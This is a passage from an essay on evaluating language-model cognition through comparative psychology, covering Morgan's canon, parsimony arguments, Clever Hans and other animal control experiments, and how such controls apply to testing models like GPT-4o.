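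Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found values around 1. One possible explanation is that children use the words they know to work out new ones. The result comes from a statistical fit, not an experiment that changed how children learn, and it does not cover today's largest models. *Baby Scale* (2026) adds that improvement depends on the type of ability. With more data, models trained on transcripts from individual children improved acceptably on grammar tests but improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificially generated text.

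So the criticism that AI systems need too much data is much stronger for language than for toys. However, it concerns how efficiently a system learns, not what it can do afterwards. Someone who took twenty years to learn French may speak it as well as someone who took two. The amount of data still matters to a tester because more data makes contamination more likely.

### The mimicry trap

People sometimes credit a system with too little even after it has passed a test. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro (2026) describes people who accept that a system performed well but deny that its performance is evidence of intelligence. They are already convinced that this kind of being can't have the ability, so they dismiss any sign of it as imitation, and no behaviour could change their minds.

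Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. In 1772 eighteen prominent citizens questioned her about whether she could have written it and attested that she had. Thomas Jefferson nevertheless wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Gilestro compares only the form of the reasoning and stresses that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no equivalent in debates about AI.

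He proposes seven tests for finding this reasoning in an argument:

| Test | Question for the sceptic | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | No result could |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality unobservable? | The behaviour matches, but some "essence" is still missing |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow from what the system is? | The verdict is the same whatever the system does |
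| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | Machines face a different standard |
| Goalposts | Did you change the criterion after a system met it? | Accepted tests lose their value once a machine passes |
| Mechanism | Is your objection about how the system works, not what it does? | The process alone cancels the success |
| Contamination | Do you count learning against the system? | Training disqualifies machines, but education doesn't disqualify people |

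Gilestro argues that someone is in the trap if they fail any one of the tests for falsifiability, invisible absence or ontological precedence. The other four warning signs are objections that can be reasonable in a particular case, and they become suspicious only when someone raises such objections to every result.

He then asks sceptics to imagine that AI keeps improving and to say at what point they would concede that it is no longer just mimicking intelligence. They must choose a criterion that a tester could measure and that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal, and they must commit to it before seeing the result. For example, a sceptic who doubts that AI can reason by analogy could agree in advance that any person or machine that solves 80% of a set of newly written puzzles has that ability. "Genuine understanding" would qualify as a criterion only if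 the sceptic also said how to detect it.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that language models have no intelligence because intelligence requires processing meanings and the models process only the form of text. The conclusion follows from these premises, but Gilestro points out that no test result can count against it unless Floridi says what processing meaning would look like.

A philosopher might reply that this isn't a fault, because a claim like Searle's is about what understanding is, and people can assess it by argument without an experiment. But then its defenders can't present it as a finding from how language models perform.

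### When changing the test is fair

Sceptics can also defend moving the goalposts, because a machine's success sometimes shows that a test was bad. Many people treated skill at chess as a sign of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Deep Blue could not have played any other game without complete reprogramming. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence had learned that a machine could win at chess without being generally intelligent. Millière and Rathkopf, who warn against anthropocentric bias, likewise say that researchers should not take success on badly designed benchmarks at face value.

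A revision is fair when the critic names a specific flaw and checks whether it affected the result. One study that Gilestro criticizes compared six language models with ordinary people at judging how credible news sources were. The models agreed with experts 85–97% of the time and people did no better than chance, yet the study described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge. Gilestro reasonably sees a double standard. A sceptic could still suspect that the models had learned the reputations of well-known outlets from their training text. She could test them on articles from outlets that didn't exist during training, and she should accept the result if they still did well.

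In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that it revised its test because the original standard, the second-best player, gave too much weight to luck. One unlucky early choice could ruin a score, a flaw that would affect a human player as much as a machine. ARC Prize had also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to solve the games, and frontier models did score below 1% at launch. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and acknowledged that the model had matched or surpassed people by this measure.

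Gilestro accepts that some doubts remain even after excellent scores. One is about grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. A model trained only on text may describe a lemon well without ever having seen or tasted one. Another is about agency. A language model on its own has no lasting goals, and any it appears to have may come from the prompt and the software around it. Sceptics can turn both doubts into predictions, such as which questions about lemons a system without senses should get wrong, or how soon an agent should abandon a goal once the reminders stop.

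## Morgan's canon: what the rule says and what can justify it

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan knew that the dog had once lifted the latch by accident and got out, and had gradually learned to repeat the movement. To learn this, the dog only had to connect the movement with getting out, which requires no idea of what a latch does. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

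Morgan announced his rule for such cases in 1892 and published it in a textbook in 1894. He wrote that "in no case" may we interpret an action as the outcome of "a higher psychical faculty" (mental ability) if we can interpret it as the outcome of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". For the dog, reasoning about the latch would be the higher ability and learning by trial and error the lower one.

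A lower ability can still be a mental one. Morgan's contemporary George Romanes thought that dogs have a general idea of "good-for-eating" separate from any particular food. Morgan objected that a dog only needs to recognize particular things as good to eat, which takes less abstraction (Curry, 2023, *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*).

Some readers nevertheless read the canon as a ban on higher explanations. In 1903 Morgan added that the canon allows such explanations if we already have "independent evidence" of the higher process in that animal. For example, if the dog had opened several unfamiliar latches on the first try, Morgan could reasonably have explained its success at the gate by understanding too.

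This also gives Morgan an answer to de Waal's complaint that researchers explain an ape's prank differently from a person's. Morgan, quoted by the psychologist Roger Thomas in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (1998), says we have good grounds for knowing that our neighbours can act from higher or lower motives. He adds that if we knew as much about an animal, the scientific problem would already be solved. His answer is fair only if the same kind of evidence would count for people and animals, as Hume's dictum requires.

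Many textbooks misread the canon as advice to choose the simplest explanation, a version of the principle of parsimony, or "Ockham's razor". Thomas (2019) reports in *Morgan's Canon* that 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks made this mistake. Morgan admitted that his rule might lead people to overlook the simplest explanation. For example, "the dog understands the latch" is a simpler explanation than an accident and many repetitions. He answered that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

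### The strong and weak readings

Suppose nobody had seen how the dog learned, and both explanations fitted everything it did. On the strong reading of the canon, researchers should conclude for now that the dog learned by trial and error. On the weak reading, they should stay agnostic until a test separates the two explanations. Buckner adopts the weak reading but notes that many comparative psychologists follow the strong one.

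Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, finds both readings in Morgan's own writing. He also describes a harsher version and a milder one:

| Fitzpatrick's name | What it tells researchers |
|---|---|
| Prohibitive canon | Never explain animal behaviour by mental processes |
| Conservative canon (the strong reading) | Accept the lowest explanation that fits the evidence |
| Restraining canon (the weak reading) | Don't accept a higher explanation while a lower one is available |
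| Cautionary canon | Remember that researchers have often overrated animals |

Behaviourists favoured the prohibitive version, which assumes without evidence that only humans have mental processes. The cautionary version is harmless, but Fitzpatrick thinks students need an equally strong warning about underestimating animals.

The weak and strong readings correspond to what the philosopher Elliott Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, calls the "razor of silence" and the "razor of denial". Under the razor of silence, we stay agnostic about a further claim when we have evidence only for the first one, while under the razor of denial we reject the further claim. Sober accepts only the razor of silence as unproblematic. A lack of evidence that the dog understands latches would count against understanding only if somebody had run a test that an understanding dog would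 probably pass.

Some researchers do use the razor of denial. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that lower processes could explain the results of experiments said to show metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) in animals. He concluded from Morgan's canon that animals lack metacognition, at least until better evidence appears. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism", because a sceptic can dismiss such results by inventing a lower explanation without testing it.

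Fitzpatrick also worries that the strong reading discourages discoveries. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees dance to tell each other where food is. During that time, a critic could have said the bees were merely following the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects von Frisch might never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted that explanation at the start. This is a guess, since a scientist can accept an explanation provisionally and still test its rivals.

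Farrar and colleagues (2021) surveyed 210 animal cognition researchers, and over 70% endorsed the canon as useful, though many added qualifications. Supporters of either reading could give that answer. Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, in *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (2025), asked over 200 comparative psychologists about the canon. Critics often assume that researchers use it to favour explanations based on associative learning, in which an animal links events or actions with outcomes, over "cognitive" ones. The respondents did not appear to see the canon as making that distinction, so some criticisms may apply more to published statements of the canon than to how researchers use it.

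### Fewest processes

The canon might need no justification of its own if it were a case of Ockham's razor. In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober shows why probability theory alone does not justify it. He imagines a dog, Fido, who believes that a bone is buried in the yard. This belief is a first-order mental state because it is not about anyone's mind. If Fido also believes that his owner sees him digging, that belief is a second-order state because it is about his owner's mental state.

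If every animal with second-order states also has first-order ones, then whatever the evidence, Fido cannot be more likely to have second-order states than first-order states, just as a basket cannot be more likely to hold at least two apples than at least one. But the canon compares Fido having only first-order states with Fido having both kinds, which is like comparing exactly one apple with exactly two. We can't work out from probability theory alone which of those is more likely. We would have to look in the basket or know something about how people fill baskets.

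Statistics provides a better argument for parsimony. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit old data more closely, but part of the improvement may come from fitting accidents in the data. The Akaike Information Criterion, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{score}=\ln P(\text{data}\mid\text{best-fitting version of the model})-k$$

Here *k* is the number of adjustable numbers, and the model with the higher score should predict new data more accurately.

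Sober illustrates this with an imaginary chimpanzee that can deliver food to itself, to a neighbour, to both or to neither, all with equal effort. It feeds both 49% of the time, only itself 46%, only the neighbour 3% and neither 2%. In a model of pure selfishness, the chimpanzee cares only about its own food. The best-fitting version of this model gives 47.5% each to feeding both and feeding only itself, and 2.5% each to feeding only the neighbour and feeding neither. A more complex model, in which the chimpanzee also cares about its neighbour, can match all four percentages exactly but needs two more adjustable numbers.

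If the percentages come from 100 choices, the complex model fits better by only about 0.15, less than its extra penalty of 2, so the pure selfishness model scores better. If they come from 10,000 choices, the complex model fits better by about 14.8 and scores better overall. Enough data can therefore outweigh parsimony. Parsimony here is also a guide to prediction, and Sober points out that a model known to be false can sometimes predict better than a true one. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't measure how high a mental ability is, because an explanation that uses many separate habits could need more parameters than one that uses a single act of reasoning.

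### Fewest evolutionary changes

Another kind of parsimony can favour the higher process. Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee leaves food alone when a dominant one is facing the food. It may represent what the dominant chimpanzee sees, or it may follow a rule about which way heads and eyes point. If we count processes inside the chimpanzee, the rule is the more parsimonious explanation, because the animal must notice heads and eyes in either case and representing sight would be an extra step.

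If we count evolutionary changes instead, we can reach the opposite conclusion. People also adjust their behaviour to what others can see, and they do it by representing sight. If humans and chimpanzees inherited this ability from a common ancestor, it had to evolve only once, whereas different mechanisms for the same behaviour would have required two evolutionary changes. Biologists call this way of counting cladistic parsimony, and de Waal used it to defend humanlike explanations of chimpanzee behaviour.

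The number of evolutionary changes depends on what the common ancestor could do. If it already followed the rule about heads and eyes, chimpanzees could have kept that rule while the human line added the ability to represent sight, which also requires only one change. Sober agrees that de Waal's explanation is better on cladistic parsimony but doubts that this makes it more probable than its rival. He accepts only that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it. If that probability rose from 10% to 20%, chimpanzees would still probably lack the trait.

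Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from what looks like the same kind of parsimony. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued that chimpanzees represent what others see, because this explains many different observations at once. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that chimpanzees don't, because the observations can be explained without it. Sober proposes resolving such disagreements by finding where the hypotheses make different predictions.

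For example, a chimpanzee may avoid food that a rival can see and avoid opening a noisy box that the rival can hear. If one judgement about what the rival perceives controls both choices, chimpanzees in the same situation who take one risk should be more likely to take the other. Two unrelated rules would not produce that link. A tester would have to allow for temperament, though, since a bold chimpanzee might take both risks anyway.

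### A ranking of processes

Morgan's wording relies on a scale that ranks processes from lower to higher. He had in mind a scale of evolution, which biologists no longer accept, but researchers could instead rank processes by sophistication or by how many species have them. The philosopher Tobias Starzak argues that no such ranking can justify a general preference for lower processes. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, compares this to ranking people by beauty. Those rankings differ between cultures, but none of them justifies saying that the people at the bottom are better than those at the top.

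The best argument for preferring the lower explanation is that some simple processes are common in nature. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth points to habituation (getting used to something that keeps happening) and simple conditioning, which are known to be widespread. If nearly every species studied has a process, a newly studied species probably has it too. This is a reason, sometimes a strong one, to give the lower explanation a higher probability before the test. Fitzpatrick agrees that metacognition is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's tiny brain.

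But background knowledge can also favour the higher process, as when a species is closely related to one known to have it. The strong reading applies the same default to every animal, regardless of such differences. An animal can also have a common process that cannot explain the behaviour. Fitzpatrick cites the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who argues that traditional models of associative learning fail to explain even the standard conditioning experiments. If he is right, researchers have been treating associative learning as the safe explanation without checking how much it can explain.

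Morgan had his own evolutionary argument for the canon. Philosophers have generally thought it fatally flawed, and Sober once wrote that it fails. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) now argue that its logic is good given two of Morgan's assumptions: that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.

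On this argument, understanding latches would bring the dog no further advantage at the gate, because trial and error already gets it out. Opening the gate therefore gives us no reason to think that such understanding evolved. However, a faculty that evolved because it helped with some other task could also operate at the gate. Morgan's 1903 addition allows for this if the other task provides evidence of the faculty. Clatterbuck and Sober say that their main aim is to explain how the argument fits into Morgan's theory, not to defend the canon.

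### A safeguard against anthropomorphism

The canon may need no deep justification if it only corrects a human weakness. Karin-D'Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, says it makes researchers "dig deeper". She gives the example of a driver who moves off when the light turns green. The driver may understand that the cross traffic has stopped, may be following a learned routine, or may only have learned that waiting leads to honking. We can't tell which from seeing the car move, so we need more tests before we choose the richest explanation.

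Fitzpatrick asks why only those who propose higher explanations should have to find evidence for them. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed without direct evidence that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour. In 2008 he proposed replacing the canon with "evidentialism", the rule that we should not endorse any explanation unless the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether those are higher or lower. Like the weak reading of the canon, evidentialism stops researchers from declaring too early that the dog understands latches, but it also stops them from declaring too early that the dog doesn't.

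Statisticians begin with a null hypothesis and try to reject it, but Dacey argues in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology* that this doesn't justify a default explanation, because a null hypothesis is about measurements, while an explanation is about what produced them. Suppose the null hypothesis is that dogs trained on one latch open a new latch no faster than untrained dogs do. If the trained dogs are faster, they may understand latches, or they may just have become more willing to push things with their heads. If they are no faster, they may still understand latches but be afraid of the new one. Researchers can use the statistical test without making either explanation the default.

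Dacey also doubts that the canon corrects the right mistakes, since a rule for choosing lower faculties does not help people who misread Ham's grin. He thinks evidentialism is good advice but incomplete, because bias can affect how a researcher judges whether the evidence is sufficient. This is an objection to relying on that advice alone, and the checklists he recommends could be used alongside it.

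Mercado has the opposite worry, that evidence about animals rarely settles anything. He writes that the canon leads to unjustified verdicts but that empiricism "gives rise to deadlocked juries". Indecision is a real drawback, but researchers who can't decide should gather more evidence, not default to the explanation that ranks lowest on a psychological scale. Curry suggests a modest role for the canon by comparing it to a Quaker gun, a log made to look like a cannon. The canon can't refute a hypothesis, but it makes people think twice before advancing one.

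### What "lower" can mean in a language model

A language model has no evolutionary ancestors, so we cannot rank its processes by how many related species have them or by when they evolved. We also cannot rely on what seems easy to us. A person would find it much harder to memorize a million sums than to learn to carry digits, but a model might not. We could call a process lower if it appears earlier in training or in smaller models. This would suggest which processes are available to a model, but not which one produced a particular answer.

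It is more useful to call a process lower when it gives correct answers over a narrower range of cases. This fits the working definition of understanding as an ability that holds reliably across varied contexts. If a model answers addition questions correctly, at least three narrower processes might explain it:

| Possible process | How it could give the right answer | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
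| Recall of training text | The same sum appeared in the training data | Sums that did not appear there |
| Interpolation between similar items | The model blends the answers to nearby sums | The exact final digits of new, long sums |
| Use of a surface cue | On a multiple-choice test, the correct option is usually the middle-sized number | Tests where the correct option is equally often the largest or smallest |

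Each of these is a serious rival only if the model has the process and the process is enough to produce the behaviour. Morgan's explanation of his dog met both conditions, because he had seen the dog learn by trial and error, and such learning was enough for it to open the gate.

Language models can recall some text, such as famous passages, word for word. Recall may be enough for a model to answer 7 + 5, but it is not enough to add random twenty-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ possible pairs of such numbers, while the training sets described earlier contain up to about 10¹³ words. Even if every word were a different solved sum, the chance that a random pair was among them would be about 1 in 10²⁷. If a model without a calculator reliably got such sums right, it could not be doing so by recalling the answers.

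A complete table of every twenty-digit sum would explain the behaviour, but no model could contain one, because even a hundred trillion weights would be far too few to store so many answers. A critic who proposes a hidden table is therefore describing a process that the model doesn't have.

Even if a tester rules out recall and the table, that does not show that the model can add numbers of any length, because its procedure might work for twenty digits and fail for forty. The tester should look for that limit instead of choosing between "real addition" and "mere memory" in advance.

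Researchers can sometimes point to a specific rival explanation, such as Claude Sonnet 4's stated rule about the size of colour labels in the experiment by Beger and colleagues. Such a rule is much better evidence of a narrow process than a general remark that models use shortcuts.

Morgan's evolutionary argument has a partial counterpart in AI training, which changes a model's weights to improve its predictions. If a model already predicts a common sum well by recall, an ability to add would improve that prediction very little, but it would help with sums that the model cannot recall. So success on well-known questions gives us little reason to suspect a general ability, and success on new ones gives us more. The assumption that higher faculties require lower ones is harder to apply to models, because a model could have a procedure for addition without remembering any particular sum.

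If a model passes a well-known exam, someone who accepts the strong reading of the canon concludes that it memorized the answers, while someone who accepts the weak reading says the pass doesn't show whether it did. Under Fitzpatrick's evidentialism, the claim that it memorized them also needs evidence, such as copies of the questions in the training data and a much lower score on new questions of equal difficulty.

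### Why "it only predicts the next token" names no rival

Saying that a model "only predicts the next token" describes its output and leaves open how the model arrives at it. A model that gives "75" a high probability after "48 + 27 =" is predicting the next token whether it recalls the sum, blends the answers to similar sums, or adds the units and carries the one. The phrase is therefore not the lower explanation that Morgan's canon tells us to prefer, though people often use it as if it were.

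In Sober's example, "the basket holds at least one apple" doesn't compete with "the basket holds exactly two", because both can be true. Similarly, "the model predicts the next token" is true whether or not the model can add, so no test result could favour it over the claim that the model adds. It also doesn't tell us how probable a correct answer is, so we can't compare likelihoods until someone specifies how the model makes its predictions. Saying that Morgan's dog moved its muscles has the same problem, since that would be true even if the dog understood latches.

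A critic can turn the remark into a rival explanation by specifying a process, for example that the model predicts the next token by copying the answer to the most similar sum in its training text. This version can be tested, because a model that worked that way would usually get the final digits of new twenty-digit sums wrong.

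## Control tests that rule out simpler explanations

Once a critic has named a rival process, a tester can look for a situation in which that process and the ability in question would give different results. Psychologists call a version of the test that uses such a situation a control condition. The best-known examples come from tests of the horse Clever Hans in a Berlin courtyard.

### Clever Hans

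In 1904 a horse called Clever Hans could apparently add, read, tell the time and name musical notes. He tapped out his answers with a hoof. Fraud seemed unlikely, because Hans also answered other people's questions while his owner, von Osten, was away.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that the horse Hans was getting his answers from whoever questioned him. Pfungst explains in *Clever Hans* that a horse that can read numbers should succeed whether or not the questioner knows the number, while one that depends on the questioner should fail when the questioner doesn't know it. Pfungst therefore showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see. Hans got 8% of these 49 trials right, compared with 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. For example, he tapped 14 times for an 8 that only he could see, but 8 times when the questioner knew the number was 8.

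For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated each sum with the total known to them, he got 29 of 31. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial to address the objection that Hans was tired or confused by the conditions, since tiredness would have lowered both scores.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 6% right when the questioner was certainly out of his sight and 89% right when he could see the questioner. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

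A control can fail to block the cue it is meant to remove. When Hans wore smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had glimpsed the questioner, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as "out of sight", which would have raised the horse's score without visual help from 24% to about 53%. In another test, Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, knew the answers for those four.

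Pfungst also found the cue. Questioners leaned slightly forward after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up a tiny distance when Hans reached the right number. Observers with stopwatches timed the jerk and the horse's reaction to check which came first. Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making the movements deliberately. The rival explanation therefore described a real process that was enough to produce the behaviour.

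Pfungst concluded that Hans could not count, but his controls showed only that Hans had not been counting. Hans had always had somebody to watch, so he had never needed to learn to count, and nobody knows what he might have learned from a teacher who gave no cues.

### Matching without a sample

In a matching-to-sample task, an animal sees a sample picture and earns a reward by choosing the matching picture from several. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, describe a 1967 study by D. N. Farrer in which chimpanzees did this with over 90% accuracy. They still chose correctly when Farrer left out the sample, so they must have memorized which picture was right in each arrangement instead of comparing the pictures. Rane and colleagues say the chimpanzees learned 17 separate discriminations, while Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos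 (1975), in *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey*, say they memorized 24 problems.

Bruner and colleagues found the same thing in their own monkeys. One scored 98% on 200 four-choice problems with no sample shown, where chance is 25%. Of 21 monkeys trained on the same 40 two-choice problems, 11 memorized the answers and 10 matched the pictures. The two groups learned equally fast, and the researchers could distinguish them only by running trials without a sample.

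To keep monkeys from memorizing the answers, Bruner and colleagues showed each pair of pictures in all four possible ways, with either picture correct and on either side, and shuffled the order of the problems. The pair alone then gave no clue to the answer without the sample. None of the 13 monkeys who trained only on these problems memorized them. Monkeys who had memorized the earlier problems also switched to matching the sample when they received the new ones, so their earlier memorizing didn't show that they couldn't match.

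The same caution applies to Farrer's chimpanzees. In *Spontaneous Transfer of Matching by Infant Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Oden, Thompson and Premack (1988) trained four infant chimpanzees to match using only two items. The chimpanzees then matched new items, including solid objects and fabric swatches, without feedback on their choices.

Machines can also get equal scores through different processes. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a comparison between trained controllers for walking robots and a simple program that repeats a rhythm without using sensors. The simple program was competitive on the usual tests. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse and the simple program kept working.

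### Number or amount of ink

Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace wanted to know whether macaques can judge how many things are in a picture. If all the dots were the same size, four dots would cover twice the area of two, so a monkey could choose the larger number just by choosing the picture with more ink.

A tester can fix the total inked area at 40 square millimetres, so that each dot covers 20 in the picture of two and 10 in the picture of four. The monkey can then no longer use the total amount of ink to tell the pictures apart, but it can still succeed by choosing the picture with the smaller dots. The tester must therefore also vary dot size so that it doesn't correlate with number. Brannon and Terrace used seven sets of pictures, each designed to block a different way of succeeding without number.

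### When more examples change the strategy

Testers can also make memorizing impractical. Rane and colleagues cite an experiment by Kent Bodily and colleagues, who gave pigeons a matching task and varied only the number of pictures. The pigeons memorized small sets, such as 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule with larger sets of up to 768.

In *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (2007), Katz, Wright and Bodily describe a similar result for judging whether two pictures are the same or different. Eight pictures make 64 ordered pairs, while 1,024 make over a million. The experimenters started with eight pictures, increased the number in steps, and tested the animals on new pictures between steps. Monkeys did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones once they had trained on 128 pictures, and pigeons did so after 256.

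The extra practice might have explained the result, so another group of pigeons trained for just as long on the original eight pictures. They did no better than chance with new pictures. But a large training set isn't always necessary. In a matching task, pigeons that had to peck the sample 20 times before choosing needed only three training pictures, perhaps because the pecking made them attend to the sample.

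Katz and colleagues recommend test pictures that differ from the training pictures and appear only once, so that the animal can't learn the answers during the test. They also want accuracy on new pictures to equal accuracy on familiar ones. If guessing would give 50% and a pigeon gets 90% right on familiar pictures but 70% on new ones, it may be using the rule on some trials and something else on the rest. Equal accuracy is a useful standard for claiming full mastery, but 70% could still be evidence of a partial ability.

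### The bouncing circle

The results of control tests can also have rival explanations. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, follows a dispute about infants from 2007 to 2024.

J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed infants, some only six months old, a puppet show in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and slid back. In one episode a triangle pushed the circle up to the top, and in the other a square pushed it down. Afterwards the infants usually reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpers. They also ran controls for simpler preferences, such as liking upward movement, and found no clear preference in those.

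In 2012 a group led by D. Scarf noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, and that the infants might just have liked the bouncing. They tested this by making the circle bounce only after it was helped, only after it was hindered, or in both cases. The infants' choices followed the bouncing, and when the circle bounced in both cases, their choices split evenly.

Hamlin replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that small changes in Scarf's puppet show had made it hard for infants to see that the circle was trying to climb, and therefore that another puppet was helping it. In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

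This is strong evidence against the preference Hamlin reported. Infants might still be able to tell helping from hindering without preferring either puppet. Mitchell complains that AI researchers seldom test one another's explanations this persistently.

### Principles for testing models

Rane and colleagues draw five principles from research on animals:

| Principle | Example with animals | Use with a language model |
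|---|---|---|
| Design controls as an adversary would | Remove the sample from a matching task | Check whether remembered facts could supply the answer |
| Vary the materials | Change the size of dots as well as their number | Change names and symbols that shouldn't matter |
| Study the kinds of failure | Record which pairs an animal confuses | Look for conditions under which errors cluster |
| Separate behaviour from mechanism | Call meerkats' behaviour "functional" teaching | Call success on belief tests "functional" theory of mind |
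| Meet the subject where it is | Don't judge a fish by whether it can ride a bicycle | Write suitable prompts and allow for the lack of a body |

Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey and do so less as the pups grow. This looks like teaching, but most definitions require a teacher to represent what the pupil knows. The term "functional teaching" describes the adults' behavior without claiming that they represent anything about the pups' knowledge.

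Mitchell's six principles overlap with these, but her first is that testers should watch for anthropomorphism in their own judgement. She also wants researchers to investigate the mechanism behind a success, not just describe the success in careful words. She recommends asking a model the same question repeatedly, since one correct answer may not be typical.

### GPT-4o and seven items in order

Rane and colleagues tried out their principles on transitive inference, the ability to work out how two things compare from how each compares with a third. For example, if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. Researchers have studied this ability in animals from rats to wasps. The case study used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024.

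In the main version, GPT-4o received six statements that put seven items in order, then a question about two of the items. Some prompts used the words "bigger than" and others used the symbol ">". The items were animal names in their true order of size, animal names in the reverse order, or random eight-character strings. A separate version replaced the statements with feedback on the model's choices.

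| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short problems (A or C, B or D) | 100% |
| Seven animals in true order | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Seven words, feedback only | 40% |

GPT-4o could have answered the questions about animals in their true order without using the statements, because its training data includes plenty of text about the sizes of elephants and mice. Reversing the order controls for this. A model that relied only on general knowledge would then score 0%, and one that relied only on the statements would do as well as before. GPT-4o scored 78%, which suggests that it mostly used the statements but that general knowledge sometimes interfered. It had no such knowledge about the random strings, so its score of 92% on those is better evidence that it could draw the inference.

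When a question repeated one of the six statements, GPT-4o made more errors near the middle of the list than at the beginning or the very end. People and animals show a similar pattern when they learn lists. GPT-4o also did better when the two items were further apart, for example when comparing B with F rather than B with D. Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect and have found it in people, pigeons and macaques.

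In the feedback version, GPT-4o saw two words, chose one, and was told "correct" or "incorrect". Seven words had a hidden order, and the model practised each of the six neighbouring pairs ten times. It learned them within three to five tries. Rane and colleagues then tested it on new pairs from the middle of the order. They left out the two end words because one had always been right and the other always wrong, so the model could have used that alone to answer correctly. It scored 40%, roughly what guessing would produce.

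Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a generalizable ability for transitive inference, but a safer conclusion is that its ability did not extend to this task. If A beats B and B beats C, it doesn't logically follow that A beats C, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Many animals that learn such pairs nevertheless choose as if the items were in order.

Animals can make transitive choices in more than one way. Comparative psychologists at Drake University report in *relational learning* that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, impaired these choices only in pigeons that were not relying on how rewarding each item had been. Passing the feedback task would therefore not have shown that GPT-4o was reasoning logically.

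Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, use errors to distinguish two strategies. Someone who already has a rough ranking of sizes finds distant pairs easiest to compare, such as a windmill and a toaster. Someone who reasons through newly stated relations finds distant pairs hardest, because each extra step can introduce an error. Forty people showed the first pattern with an order they had learned and the second with new items. Fifteen of 18 language models also showed both patterns. Russin and colleagues know of no nonhuman animal that has shown the step-by-step pattern.

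They also gave models statements that reversed a real order, such as that of countries by population. Allowing more step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in 98 of 110 combinations of model and topic, so models can often overcome the interference that lowered GPT-4o's score. But these models received the relations in words, and we can't infer from the results how they would do with feedback alone. GPT-4o's distance effect on new strings was also the opposite of the effect most of these models showed with new items, so the pattern may depend on the model or the prompt.

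### A subject that has read the literature

Unlike Hans, a language model may have been trained on accounts of the classic experiments, including the correct answers and the controls that exposed earlier subjects. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception that tests transitive inference, therefore uses invented names so that models can't answer from remembered facts.

A puzzle with invented names still has its familiar form, so a stricter control changes the correct answer. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If the tester instead writes that the bat costs $1, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that still answers "5 cents" has probably recalled the old solution. But people may misread the new version too, so the tester should also give it to them. Mitchell and Martha Lewis made this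 kind of comparison with altered letter-string analogies, and later researchers have altered stories about false beliefs.

New questions don't help if they contain the same accidental clue as the old ones. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features can predict language models' answers on benchmarks. Rewritten questions can also become contaminated after publication, because developers may train the next model on them. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, published 800 of his original 1,000 and kept the other 200 private.

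Jonathan Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews describe a wider difficulty they call the "gaming problem". They raised it about sentience, the capacity to feel. An injured animal that guards its wound gives some evidence of pain, partly because it didn't learn to do this from human descriptions of pain. A chatbot has learned from many such descriptions, so even if nobody intends it, the chatbot may write convincingly about pain whether or not it feels any.

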